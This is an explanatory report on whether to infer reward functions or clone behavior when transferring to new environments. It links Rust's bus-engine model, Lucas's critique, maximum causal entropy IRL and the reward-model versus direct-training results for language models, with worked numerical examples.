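# Learning rewards or copying behavior: what structural econometrics says about transfer to new environments

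## Structural and reduced-form models, and their counterparts in machine learning

Structural econometrics tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices from records of those choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of machine-learning methods, has nearly the same goal. An IRL algorithm takes demonstrations of a task, such as logs of human driving, and infers a reward function, which is a numerical score for situations and actions that the demonstrator appears to be maximizing. The demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert" or "agent", is the person or system whose decisions are recorded.

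Each field also has a simpler tool. Economists can fit a reduced-form model, which summarizes statistically how choices vary with circumstances, without modeling preferences. Engineers can use behavioral cloning, which fits a decision rule directly to recorded pairs of situation and action, much as an image classifier is trained on labeled photographs. The choice of tool matters most when the data come from one environment (the source environment) and someone needs to choose actions or predict people's behavior in a changed one (the target environment).

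### A car tax that had hardly changed

Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Suppose the government wants to know what a lower rate would do. An analyst with a reduced-form model would compare car purchases in years with different rates. But Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Danish rate had varied too little for this comparison. The data were very detailed, but almost all of them described behavior under a high tax.

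Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) used the structural approach in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*. They used nearly 39 million observations of Danish car ownership to estimate what consumers want from a car and what they will give up for it. This is possible even if the tax never changes, because buyers still weigh price against a car's age and type. The economists then changed the tax in the model and used the estimated preferences to compute the new market equilibrium. In their simulations, a lower registration tax on new cars raises total tax revenue. Combining the cut with a higher fuel tax also increases welfare and car ownership, while people drive less, own younger cars and emit less CO2.

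The welfare result requires preferences because a summary of purchases does not measure how well off buyers are. If Denmark had changed its tax rate often, an analyst could have forecast purchases without estimating preferences, by adding the rate to a reduced-form model as an explanatory variable and estimating its effect. The structural model fits the Danish data well, but those data come from the high-tax regime, so the fit cannot confirm the model's forecast for a low tax.

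### Why preferences might outlast an intervention

Economists call a tax change a policy, but in machine learning a policy is a decision rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This report uses "policy" in the machine learning sense and "intervention" for a government measure.

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) gives the reason economists expect preferences to stay the same under an intervention that changes decision rules. The large forecasting models of the time consisted of fitted decision rules, such as how much households spend out of their income. But a household's best rule depends on what it expects to happen, and an intervention changes those expectations. Lucas's simplest case is a temporary surcharge on income tax. Taxpayers who know that the surcharge will end keep spending much as before, out of a smaller disposable income, so the fitted ratio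 of spending to disposable income jumps at once although their tastes have not changed. Lucas wrote that one would expect a quantity that reflects tastes and technology, such as people's willingness to work more now and less later, to be reasonably stable over time. He does not prove that it is stable; his argument establishes only that the rules will change. He also grants that the forecasting models did well at short-term prediction, where the problem seldom matters.

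### Markov decision processes and the bus engines of Madison

Both fields describe the demonstrator's problem as a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes a sequence of choices with uncertain consequences. A classic example comes from Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, had to decide again and again whether to keep a bus's engine or to put in a rebuilt one. Rust had ten years of monthly records and estimated his model on 104 buses. The parts of the process, with their counterparts in Zurcher's problem, are these:

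- The **state** $s$ describes the situation. For Zurcher it is the mileage since the last engine replacement.
- The **action** $a$ is the choice: keep or replace.
- The **reward** $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff, in this case the month's costs with a minus sign.
- The **transition law** $p(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state $s'$. Keeping the engine adds a month's driving to the mileage, and replacing it sets the mileage back to zero.
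- The **discount factor** $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next month's payoff relative to this month's.

The decision maker wants the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)$, the discounted sum of all future rewards. The best attainable sum from state $s$, written $V(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

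$Q(s,a)$ is the total value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It therefore combines the reward with the transition law, so any policy derived from it depends on both.

Caltech lecture notes give Zurcher's full payoff. Keeping an engine with mileage $x$ costs him $c(x)$ for the month, and replacing it costs a lump sum $RC$ plus the running cost of a fresh engine, $c(0)$. The function $c$ covers maintenance, fuel, insurance, and Zurcher's sense of how much goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers aboard. Company records don't include that last item, so Rust had to infer it from Zurcher's decisions.

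In Rust's data, replacing an engine cost about 25 percent more on the newer buses than on the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Someone minimizing costs would do this only if running costs climbed faster with mileage on the newer buses, so Rust concludes that they did. In a footnote he calls the whole exercise an "inverse" problem, because operations researchers derive the best replacement strategy from an objective, while he was working back from the strategy to the objective. Machine learning researchers took up the same problem thirteen years later under the name IRL.

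### The softmax rule, from shocks the analyst cannot see

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy picks one action in each state, apart from ties. Records of real decisions do not fit this pattern. Among the 1975 buses, which all had the same engine model, Zurcher replaced one engine at 121,300 miles and another at 387,300. If mileage were all that mattered to him, he would have replaced every engine at the same cutoff. A model with a single cutoff gives probability zero to many of his choices, so a statistician cannot fit it to his records.

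Rust's answer is that Zurcher knew things the odometer does not register, such as the condition of a particular engine. The model adds to the reward of each action a shock $\varepsilon(a)$, which the decision maker observes and the analyst does not. Zurcher still takes the single best action, the one with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. To an outsider who sees only the mileage, his choice looks random. If the shocks are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, the probability of each action has a simple form:

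$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax rule, and economists call it the multinomial logit. The value of a state changes to match:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\},$$

with $Q$ defined from $V$ exactly as before. This is the soft Bellman equation, in which a smooth function takes the place of the maximum.

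The noise scale $\sigma$ determines how closely choices follow values. Suppose keeping an engine is worth one unit more than replacing it. The softmax rule then gives keeping a probability of 73 percent with $\sigma=1$, 98 percent with $\sigma=0.25$, and 56 percent with $\sigma=4$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the rule approaches always choosing the single best action.

The assumptions about the shocks are largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust say that other natural distributions, such as the normal, give no closed-form formula and require far more computation. The assumption that shocks are independent from month to month is hard to believe in the bus case, since an engine with a hidden fault in March probably still has it in April.

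### The same rule, from a taste for mixed choice

Maximum causal entropy IRL arrives at the softmax rule from a different starting point. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method in a 2010 paper, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. It begins with features, which are measurable aspects of behavior that might matter to the demonstrator. For a driver, these might be distance, hills and time in traffic. The analyst computes the demonstrator's average discounted total of each feature. Many policies would produce the same totals, so the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one, on the principle that a model should not include any pattern the data do not require.

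In a single state, entropy is $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. "Causal" means that the method counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, not the randomness of the environment.

Solving this constrained problem produces one multiplier for each feature, and these multipliers serve as the weights of a reward function. The resulting policy is the one that would suit a decision maker who maximizes reward plus $\sigma$ times entropy. In any one state, such a person picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximize

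$$\sum_a q_a\,Q(s,a)+\sigma H(q).$$

With a multiplier $\eta$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, the first-order condition for each $q_a$ is $Q(s,a)-\sigma(\log q_a+1)-\eta=0$. So $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, which is the softmax rule. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives $\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, the value in the soft Bellman equation.

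*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models match on the full dynamic problem when the noise scale and the weight on entropy are both one. With the same reward and discount factor, they yield the same values, the same policy and the same probability for every sequence of states and actions, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

The two models still explain variation in behavior differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher never randomizes, and his behavior seems to vary because he has reasons the analyst cannot see. In the entropy model, the demonstrator likes randomizing for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear, economically, why anyone would. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) describes a more natural interpretation from earlier work, in which the entropy term represents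 the effort of processing information. Under this interpretation, choosing blindly takes no effort, and the effort grows as a person discriminates more sharply between actions.

Which account is right matters to anyone who wants to use the fitted policy. Under Rust's assumptions, the average shock attached to an action, given that the decision maker chose it, equals $-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$. If Zurcher rarely takes an action in some state, he takes it there only when he has an unusually good hidden reason. Averaged over actions, this shock equals $\sigma H(\pi)$, so the entropy term in Rust's model measures the benefit of private knowledge. Software that replaced engines at random, with Zurcher's frequencies at each mileage, would reproduce his statistics but get none of that benefit, because at any given mileage it would be as likely to replace a sound engine as a failing one.

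### The correspondence, line by line

Rawat and Rust liken structural models to IRL and reduced-form models to imitation learning, the broader family that includes behavioral cloning.

| Structural econometrics | Machine learning | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule, fitted as a reduced-form model | Cloned policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Preferences, or utility | Reward function | $r(s,a)$ |
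| Beliefs about what follows from each choice | Transition law, or dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ |
| Shocks the analyst cannot see | Entropy bonus | $\sigma$ |
| Structural estimation | Inverse reinforcement learning | from $\pi$ back to $r$ |
| Intervention | New dynamics in the target environment | a different $p$ |
| Counterfactual prediction | Transfer | from $r$ and the new $p$ to a new $\pi$ |

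A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen under conditions that differ from those in the data. The Danish tax fits the row for interventions a little loosely. A tax cut changes what a buyer pays, a part of the reward that the analyst can look up. It does not change the part the analyst had to estimate, which is how buyers trade money against a car's qualities.

A simplified version of the bus problem illustrates the last two rows. Ignore discounting and shocks, and let the monthly running cost be $k$ times the mileage on the engine. If a bus covers $m$ miles a month and gets a new engine every $T$ months, the average monthly cost is $RC/T+kmT/2$. The best interval is $T=\sqrt{2RC/(km)}$, which means replacing the engine at $\sqrt{2RC\,m/k}$ miles. Suppose the city then doubles every bus's monthly mileage. This changes the transition law but not the reward, since $k$ and $RC$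 stay the same. The best replacement mileage rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41 percent. A policy cloned from the old records would still replace engines at the old mileage, though its average cost would be only about 6 percent above the minimum. An analyst who had recovered $k$ and $RC$ could calculate the new rule without any data from the new schedule.

Ng and Russell saw this attraction when they posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to learn skilled behavior from a demonstrator and to find out what reward a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimizing. They favored rewards over policies because, in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The bus example supports this claim for the true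 reward, since two numbers, $k$ and $RC$, are enough to find the right mileage at any level of use. The claim is weaker for an inferred reward, because many different rewards fit the same recorded behavior and can imply different behavior once the dynamics change.

### Predicting people and building agents

Economists mostly use reward functions to predict what people will do after an intervention and whether it will leave them better off, while engineers mostly use them to get an agent to perform a task. Gleave and Toyer note that it is often easier to state the goal of a task than to spell out every step, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximize a reward) can then work out the steps. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write down the goal either, but engineers can instead infer a reward from demonstrations.

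Engineers built the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. Researchers working on Google Maps inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, used it to recommend routes, and measured a 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality. An economist with the same data would more likely ask how drivers would respond to a new toll. A forecast of their response should include their habits and mistakes, because these will continue after the toll is introduced, but there is no reason to reproduce drivers' mistakes when recommending routes.

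The economist must also consider what drivers know. Lucas argued that people's responses to an intervention are predictable only when they and the analyst agree on what the new conditions are, so a forecast based on perfectly estimated preferences can still fail if the public hasn't understood the change. An engineer can avoid this problem by training the agent in the target environment or a good simulation of it. But the agent then does whatever scores highest under the estimated reward, including things no demonstrator ever did, so it will act on any errors in the estimate.

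## When copying behavior is enough and when a reward is needed

Whether copying the demonstrator's policy is enough depends mainly on what differs between the source and target environments. If nothing differs, copying takes less work than inferring a reward and often performs just as well. If the target is new but its conditions fall within the recorded range, a policy that takes those conditions as input can often handle it. A reward is needed when the dynamics or payoffs change in a way the records do not cover, or when someone wants to know how much a change helps or harms people.

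### Cloning in an unchanged environment

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, show why cloning is easier than inferring a reward. Their method infers a reward by minimizing the sum of two errors. The first is the average of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded choices, which is large when the softmax rule gives the demonstrator's choices low probability. The second measures how far the estimated values are from satisfying the soft Bellman equation. Cloning minimizes only the first error, so every solution to their reward problem also solves the cloning problem, but some cloning solutions don't solve the reward problem. Cloning also needs no information about which state follows each action. Kang and colleagues call cloning "often sufficient" for reproducing a demonstrator's actions under the same dynamics and incentives.

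The traditional objection to cloning concerns long tasks. Suppose a clone of a careful driver steers slightly wrong and drifts toward the shoulder. The driver never went there, so the records don't show what to do there, and the clone's next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. In the standard analysis, a task has $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and $R$, and the clone picks a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits, or about $H\epsilon$ mistakes per run. Each mistake could lose the entire reward, so the expected loss can be as large as $RH\epsilon$. If every step offers a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$, and doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss.

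Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can do much better than this. They study cloning by maximum likelihood, which selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a clone fitted to $n$ recorded runs satisfies

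$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the clone. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, a maximum total reward of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,400 recorded runs guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof counts runs instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. The clone loses nothing on a run without disagreement and at most $R$ on any other run, so its expected loss is at most $R\rho$. Both policies pass through the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever policy is in control. The clone may end up anywhere after its first mistake, but the bound already assumes a loss of $R$ for that run.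 Maximum likelihood keeps $\rho$ small because it fits the probabilities of whole runs.

The guarantee is weaker in some common situations. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, so the guarantee again depends on the task's length. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step avoids this. When demonstrators vary their choices, as in the softmax model, the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. With a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length.

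Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game Beamrider. When they lengthened the runs from 50 to 500 steps, the clone's loss stayed about the same in the walking task and fell slightly in the game. In a third task, in which a small language model closes a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the loss grew with the length of the sequence. They attribute the increase to the task itself, since longer sequences require a more complex policy.

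The conditions of these tests favored cloning. Every demonstrator was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, so the candidate policies were sure to include the right one. With human demonstrators, they may not. For example, if a maintenance superintendent's decisions depend partly on a strange engine noise from last month, no function of mileage alone can match that policy. If even the best candidate policy makes mistakes at some rate per step, the worst-case loss for a clone trained only to minimize mistakes again grows with the length of the task.

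### Compounding error and changed dynamics

Compounding error and a change of dynamics both put a clone in situations that the recordings do not cover. People often call both "distribution shift", but they have different remedies. Compounding error occurs under the original transition law and starts with the clone's own mistakes, so a perfect copy of the demonstrator would not suffer from it. More recordings reduce it, and so can DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator gives the right action for situations the clone has reached. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the demonstrator in this way has no general advantage over maximum-likelihood cloning, though it can help a great deal in particular problems. It helps, for example, when the first move is very hard to imitate but the second easily repairs a wrong first move.

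When the dynamics change, even a perfect copy of the demonstrator's behavior can fail, because the demonstrator's old rule is wrong for the new environment. More recordings from the source environment only make the copy of that rule more exact. If the demonstrator can be recorded in the target environment, the problem becomes ordinary cloning again, and there may be no reason to infer a reward.

### When the records already span the change

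Often the environment has varied in the past, and there are records of how the demonstrator responded. An online shop that has tried prices between 8 and 12 dollars can forecast its sales at 10.50 without a theory of what its customers want. Denmark's car tax was nearly constant, which ruled out this kind of reduced-form forecast. The machine-learning version is a policy $\pi(a \mid s,e)$, where $e$ describes the environment and might include a price, a speed limit, the weight of a robot's load or a map of the roads.

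This method can work very well. In the simplified bus problem, the best mileage for replacing an engine is proportional to the square root of the miles driven per month. Suppose the records cover buses that run 2,000 or 4,000 miles a month, and an analyst who doesn't know the square-root rule draws a straight line between the two replacement mileages. For a bus that runs 3,000 miles a month, the line is only 1.4 percent too low. At 8,000 miles a month, far outside the data, it is 12 percent too high, which raises average costs by less than 1 percent. For the same 8,000-mile-a-month bus, a clone of the policy for 2,000-mile-a-month buses that ignores monthly mileage would replace the engine at half the right mileage and raise average costs by 25 percent.

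A structural model also requires the analyst to assume that people maximize something and to specify what they know, while a conditioned policy requires neither. If customers are slow to notice a price change, the records already reflect this, and the forecast will too. There is also no optimizer searching for actions, so none can be chosen only because an error in an estimated reward makes them score well. These are good reasons to prefer a conditioned policy for predicting behavior under familiar kinds of variation, even if a structural model is available.

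Past variation can mislead, depending on why it occurred. If the bus company gave its busiest routes to its most reliable buses, a comparison across routes mixes the effect of mileage with the effect of reliability. Randomized changes avoid this problem. The description $e$ must also include everything about the change that matters to the people making the choices. In Lucas's example of a temporary tax surcharge, records of short-lived surcharges would mislead an analyst forecasting the response to a permanent one at the same rate.

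### When the change is new

A small example shows what a clone lacks when the environment changes in a new way. A traveler reaches a junction. Left leads to place G, which has a reward of 1, and Right leads to place B, which has a reward of 0. The trip ends on arrival. The discount factor is $\beta=0.9$ and the noise scale is $\sigma=0.3$. The reward arrives one step after the choice, so $Q(\text{Left})=0.9\times1=0.9$ and $Q(\text{Right})=0$. By the softmax rule,

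$$\pi(\text{Left})=\frac{e^{0.9/0.3}}{e^{0.9/0.3}+e^{0}}=\frac{e^3}{e^3+1}\approx0.953.$$

The demonstrator goes Left 95.3 percent of the time. With enough recordings, a clone does exactly the same.

If the exits are swapped, so that Left leads to B and Right leads to G, the clone still goes Left 95.3 percent of the time and therefore reaches G only 4.7 percent of the time. The reward for arriving at G has not changed, so an analyst who knows the true reward can recompute the values under the new transition law, which gives $Q(\text{Right})=0.9$ and $Q(\text{Left})=0$. The new policy goes Right, and reaches G, 95.3 percent of the time. Knowing only the old $Q$ values would not have helped, because the 0.9 for Left depended on Left leading to G.

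If the records had included days with swapped exits, and a sign showing which layout was in use, a policy conditioned on the sign would have handled the swap too. Without such days, the records contain nothing that links the new layout to a different choice.

Some changes in dynamics do little harm to a clone's performance. If Left led to G only 80 percent of the time and to B otherwise, Left would still be the better choice, and the clone would reach G 76 percent of the time, against a maximum of 80 percent. Before inferring a reward, it is therefore worth checking whether the change is likely to alter the best action in states that matter.

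If we use the recomputed policy to forecast what human travelers will do, we assume that they know about the swap. On the first morning after an unannounced swap, the clone would predict their behavior perfectly.

A change in payoffs works in much the same way. Suppose the city charges a toll worth 0.5 units of reward for going Left in the original layout. Then $Q(\text{Left})$ falls to 0.4, and the softmax rule predicts that 79 percent of travelers will still go Left. The calculation requires no data on tolls, but the reward and the toll must be on a common scale. Kang and colleagues point out that if only the payoffs change, the recorded transitions still describe the world, so an analyst can add the change to the inferred reward and compute a new policy from the old records. If the transition law changes, the analyst must model the new one.

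A reward may still not be enough. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behavior, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that what a model learns has to match the question. A learned policy can support prediction, but forecasting the effects of a toll or a road closure requires preferences that remain stable when conditions change. If many travelers respond at once, they also change the traffic, so the analyst needs a model of congestion as well as a reward. Tran and colleagues found that evidence from actual interventions and from transfer between road networks remains limited.

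Valuing an outcome also requires a reward, even when predicting behavior is easy. If the city closes the road to G, every traveler will go to B, and nobody needs a model to see that. How much the closure costs them is harder to say. In Rust's model, the junction was worth

$$V=0.3\log(e^3+1)\approx0.915$$

to a traveler before the closure, and with only B available it is worth 0. About 0.857 of the loss is the discounted reward from trips to G. The rest is the value of being free to choose the other road when there is a private reason to do so. The clone's 95.3 percent does not determine this loss, since the same percentage would result if the rewards and the noise scale were both ten times larger.

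### Language models, where the dynamics never change

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition law appends that token to the text. Engineers know this law exactly, and new kinds of questions from users change only the starting state. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each next token in a set of example answers, is behavioral cloning by maximum likelihood. Because the transition law is always the same, one might expect this cloning to be enough.

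Yet developers of the most capable models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, often with a learned reward. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why this helps. Most of their study concerns preference data, in which a person has compared two answers to the same prompt. These data are not demonstrations in the strict sense. Engineers can use the comparisons in two ways. They can fit a reward model $r$, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Or they can skip the reward model and train the language model directly to give preferred answers a higher probability. This is another form of the choice between inferring a reward and fitting a policy.

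Swamy and colleagues prove that learning a reward from human comparisons and then optimizing it leads to the same policy as training on the comparisons directly, if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of functions and the optimization is exact. The reward model is trained only on those comparisons, so its scores for new answers add no new human judgments. They also prove a related result for demonstrations: one simple version of a method that contrasts example answers with the model's own attempts makes the same updates, on average, as supervised fine-tuning.

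Their experiments came out differently. They trained models to summarize posts by two routes, starting from the same fine-tuned model and using the same human comparisons. In the direct route, they trained the model on the comparisons with a standard algorithm, direct preference optimization. In the other, they fitted a reward model, used it to rank 25 generated summaries of each post, and applied the same algorithm to the best and worst of each batch. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model route won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of data. The reward-model route could also improve a model that had already been through direct training, with no new human data.

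Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons. Perhaps the additional samples make optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. Perhaps reward models benefit more from varied data, but the advantage persisted when all the comparisons came from a single model's outputs. They did find that reward models judged new answers better than policies used as judges, a difference that also appeared on data like the training data and so needed an explanation of its own. (Reward models make serious errors too, especially when a policy is optimized hard against them.)

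They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one, and they illustrate it with a maze. A model can learn the reward by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but to learn the policy directly it needs data on which way to turn in every cell. If training needs fewer examples to find simple functions, it will learn the reward more accurately than the policy. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set. With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, because the records would show what to do everywhere.

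If this explanation is right, the reward model should not help when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also tried scoring summaries by their overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge would then need to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model gave no advantage in that test.

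Both results fit the explanation, but neither is decisive. A two-word summary also leaves almost no room for errors to compound, so an explanation based on drift would predict the same result. A reward model that cannot learn the hidden references would be of little use under any explanation. The prediction about unlimited data remains untested, since the gap did not narrow within the range of data available.

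If the explanation is right, a reward can be worth learning even when the environment doesn't change, because the reward is simple. This supports Ng and Russell's claim that reward functions are succinct, but not their claim that reward functions are transferable, because a language model's transition law is the same in training and in use.

### Fresh attempts, missing examples and fair comparisons

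Experiments from 2026 partly support and partly complicate this account. Many use a verifier, such as a program that checks answers or another model that grades them, so they compare copying with reward-based training in general, not with training on rewards inferred from demonstrations.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a verifier of 20 billion parameters beat supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model six times larger on every benchmark, as one would expect if judging is easier than writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise judgments to train models on tasks without checkable answers. The trained model won 54.6 percent of comparisons with its untrained version at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 14 billion. This fits earlier findings that the gap between judging and writing widens with model size.

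A competing explanation is that models benefit from training on their own recent attempts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that supervised fine-tuning is especially vulnerable when the example texts differ sharply from what the model itself writes. This is compounding error, which here occurs without any change in the dynamics. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests the idea directly. To shorten answers without losing accuracy, the researchers had a model attempt each question eight times, kept the correct attempts under a length limit, and trained the model on those by ordinary supervised learning. When the model kept generating fresh attempts as it learned, its answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. When it trained on larger batches it had generated in advance, with the same filter, its answers became only a little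 shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

Swamy and colleagues had doubted that fresh samples could matter in themselves, but this experiment is evidence that they do. It does not show that a reward is unnecessary, because keeping only correct, short attempts is itself a simple reward of 1 for attempts that pass and 0 for the rest.

Copying can also fail when the demonstrations omit most of the states in which the model needs help. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) concerns programs that come with machine-checkable proofs of correctness. Supervised fine-tuning on finished proofs left the model worse than before training, while reinforcement learning reached 93.5 percent success at generating code. The researchers' explanation is that a finished proof does not show what to try when the current attempt is failing.

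When demonstrations cover the task well, adding a reward can improve little on copying. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial problems in diagnosing failed AI training runs. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct solutions raised the score on the hard problems from the untrained model's 0.311 to 0.785. Reinforcement learning after that produced no detectable gain on familiar kinds of problems (0.22 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero) and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt, which probably limited reinforcement learning, since it learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

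Some earlier comparisons may also have given copying too little data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem. When they gave supervised fine-tuning the same total, about 138,000 attempts including wrong ones, it generalized about as well, and it did better with a mixture of sources. The larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and solved more problems with them on the new tasks.

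This is the same advantage that varied records give a conditioned policy. But the best mixture took 90 percent of its solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Someone who has such records can copy them, but producing them in the first place may require a reward.

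## Estimating a reward, and what one environment cannot reveal

Inferring a reward from recorded decisions usually takes two nested calculations. The outer one searches over reward functions. For each candidate, the inner one solves the decision problem to find how someone with that reward would behave, and the search adjusts the reward until this behavior fits the records as well as possible. The inner calculation takes the most computation, and the main methods differ in how they handle it. With all of these methods, rewards that fit the records equally well can lead to different predictions about what happens after a change, and no amount of data from the source environment can remove this limit.

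### Three ways to fit a reward

Analysts often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\sum_j\theta_j f_j(s,a)$, so they only have to find the weights $\theta_j$. In the simplified bus problem, the features are the engine's mileage and whether Zurcher replaces the engine, and the weights are $-k$ and $-RC$.

Rust estimated his bus model with the nested fixed point method. For each trial set of weights, a computer solves the soft Bellman equation, derives the softmax policy $\pi_\theta$, and adds up $\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recorded choices. An outer search then adjusts the weights to raise this sum, which is the log-likelihood. The solution of a Bellman equation is called a "fixed point" because putting $V$ into the right-hand side gives $V$ back. If the model is correct and the sample is large, maximum likelihood estimates are as precise as the data allow.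 The drawback is that the computer has to solve the Bellman equation again for each trial set of weights. Rawat and Rust note that each step of the usual solver takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. Five state variables with 20 possible values each give 3.2 million states, so each step takes more than $10^{19}$ operations unless the problem has special structure.

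Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in 1993. The demonstrator has already solved the decision problem, so the analyst can read the solution from the records instead of computing it. The analyst estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and then calculates what would follow from each action if the demonstrator carried on in the same way. For an engine with 100,000 miles on it, this gives the expected discounted number of future replacements and the expected discounted sum of future mileages, once for keeping the engine now and once for replacing it. If $R_j(s,a)$ is this total for feature $j$, then

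$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\sum_j\theta_j R_j(s,a)+Q_\varepsilon(s,a),$$

where $Q_\varepsilon$ is the expected value of future shocks, which also follows from the choice frequencies. None of these totals depends on the weights, so the analyst computes them only once, and finding the weights is then an ordinary logit regression.

Errors in the shortcut's estimated frequencies carry over into every later step, which is a serious problem in states with few records. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed a fix in 2002. The analyst uses the estimated reward to compute better choice probabilities, estimates the reward again, and repeats. According to Rawat and Rust, if this process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point method with less computation.

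Maximum causal entropy IRL, which selects the most random policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's, searches for the same weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight $\theta_j$ is proportional to the demonstrator's average discounted total of feature $j$ minus the total that the model predicts. If the recorded drivers spend less time on hills than the model's drivers, the algorithm lowers the weight on hills. It stops when all the totals match, which is also where the likelihood is highest.

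Feature matching still needs an inner solution in every round, but it adapts well to large problems because the analyst can estimate the model's totals from sampled runs instead of listing every state. Guided cost learning (2016) does this with a neural network as the reward, and improves the policy only partway between reward updates. Kang and colleagues call a method scalable if it can handle $20^{10}$ states, or about ten trillion. They report that several IRL methods can, but that the nested fixed point method and Hotz and Miller's method cannot. For a problem as small as Zurcher's, there is little reason to give up the precision of the nested fixed point method.

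### Why many rewards fit the same choices

Under the softmax rule, the log odds of two actions in the same state are

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\sigma}.$$

Choices therefore identify the differences between action values within a state, but not their level. Adding 100 to the value of every action in a state would not change the demonstrator's choices there.

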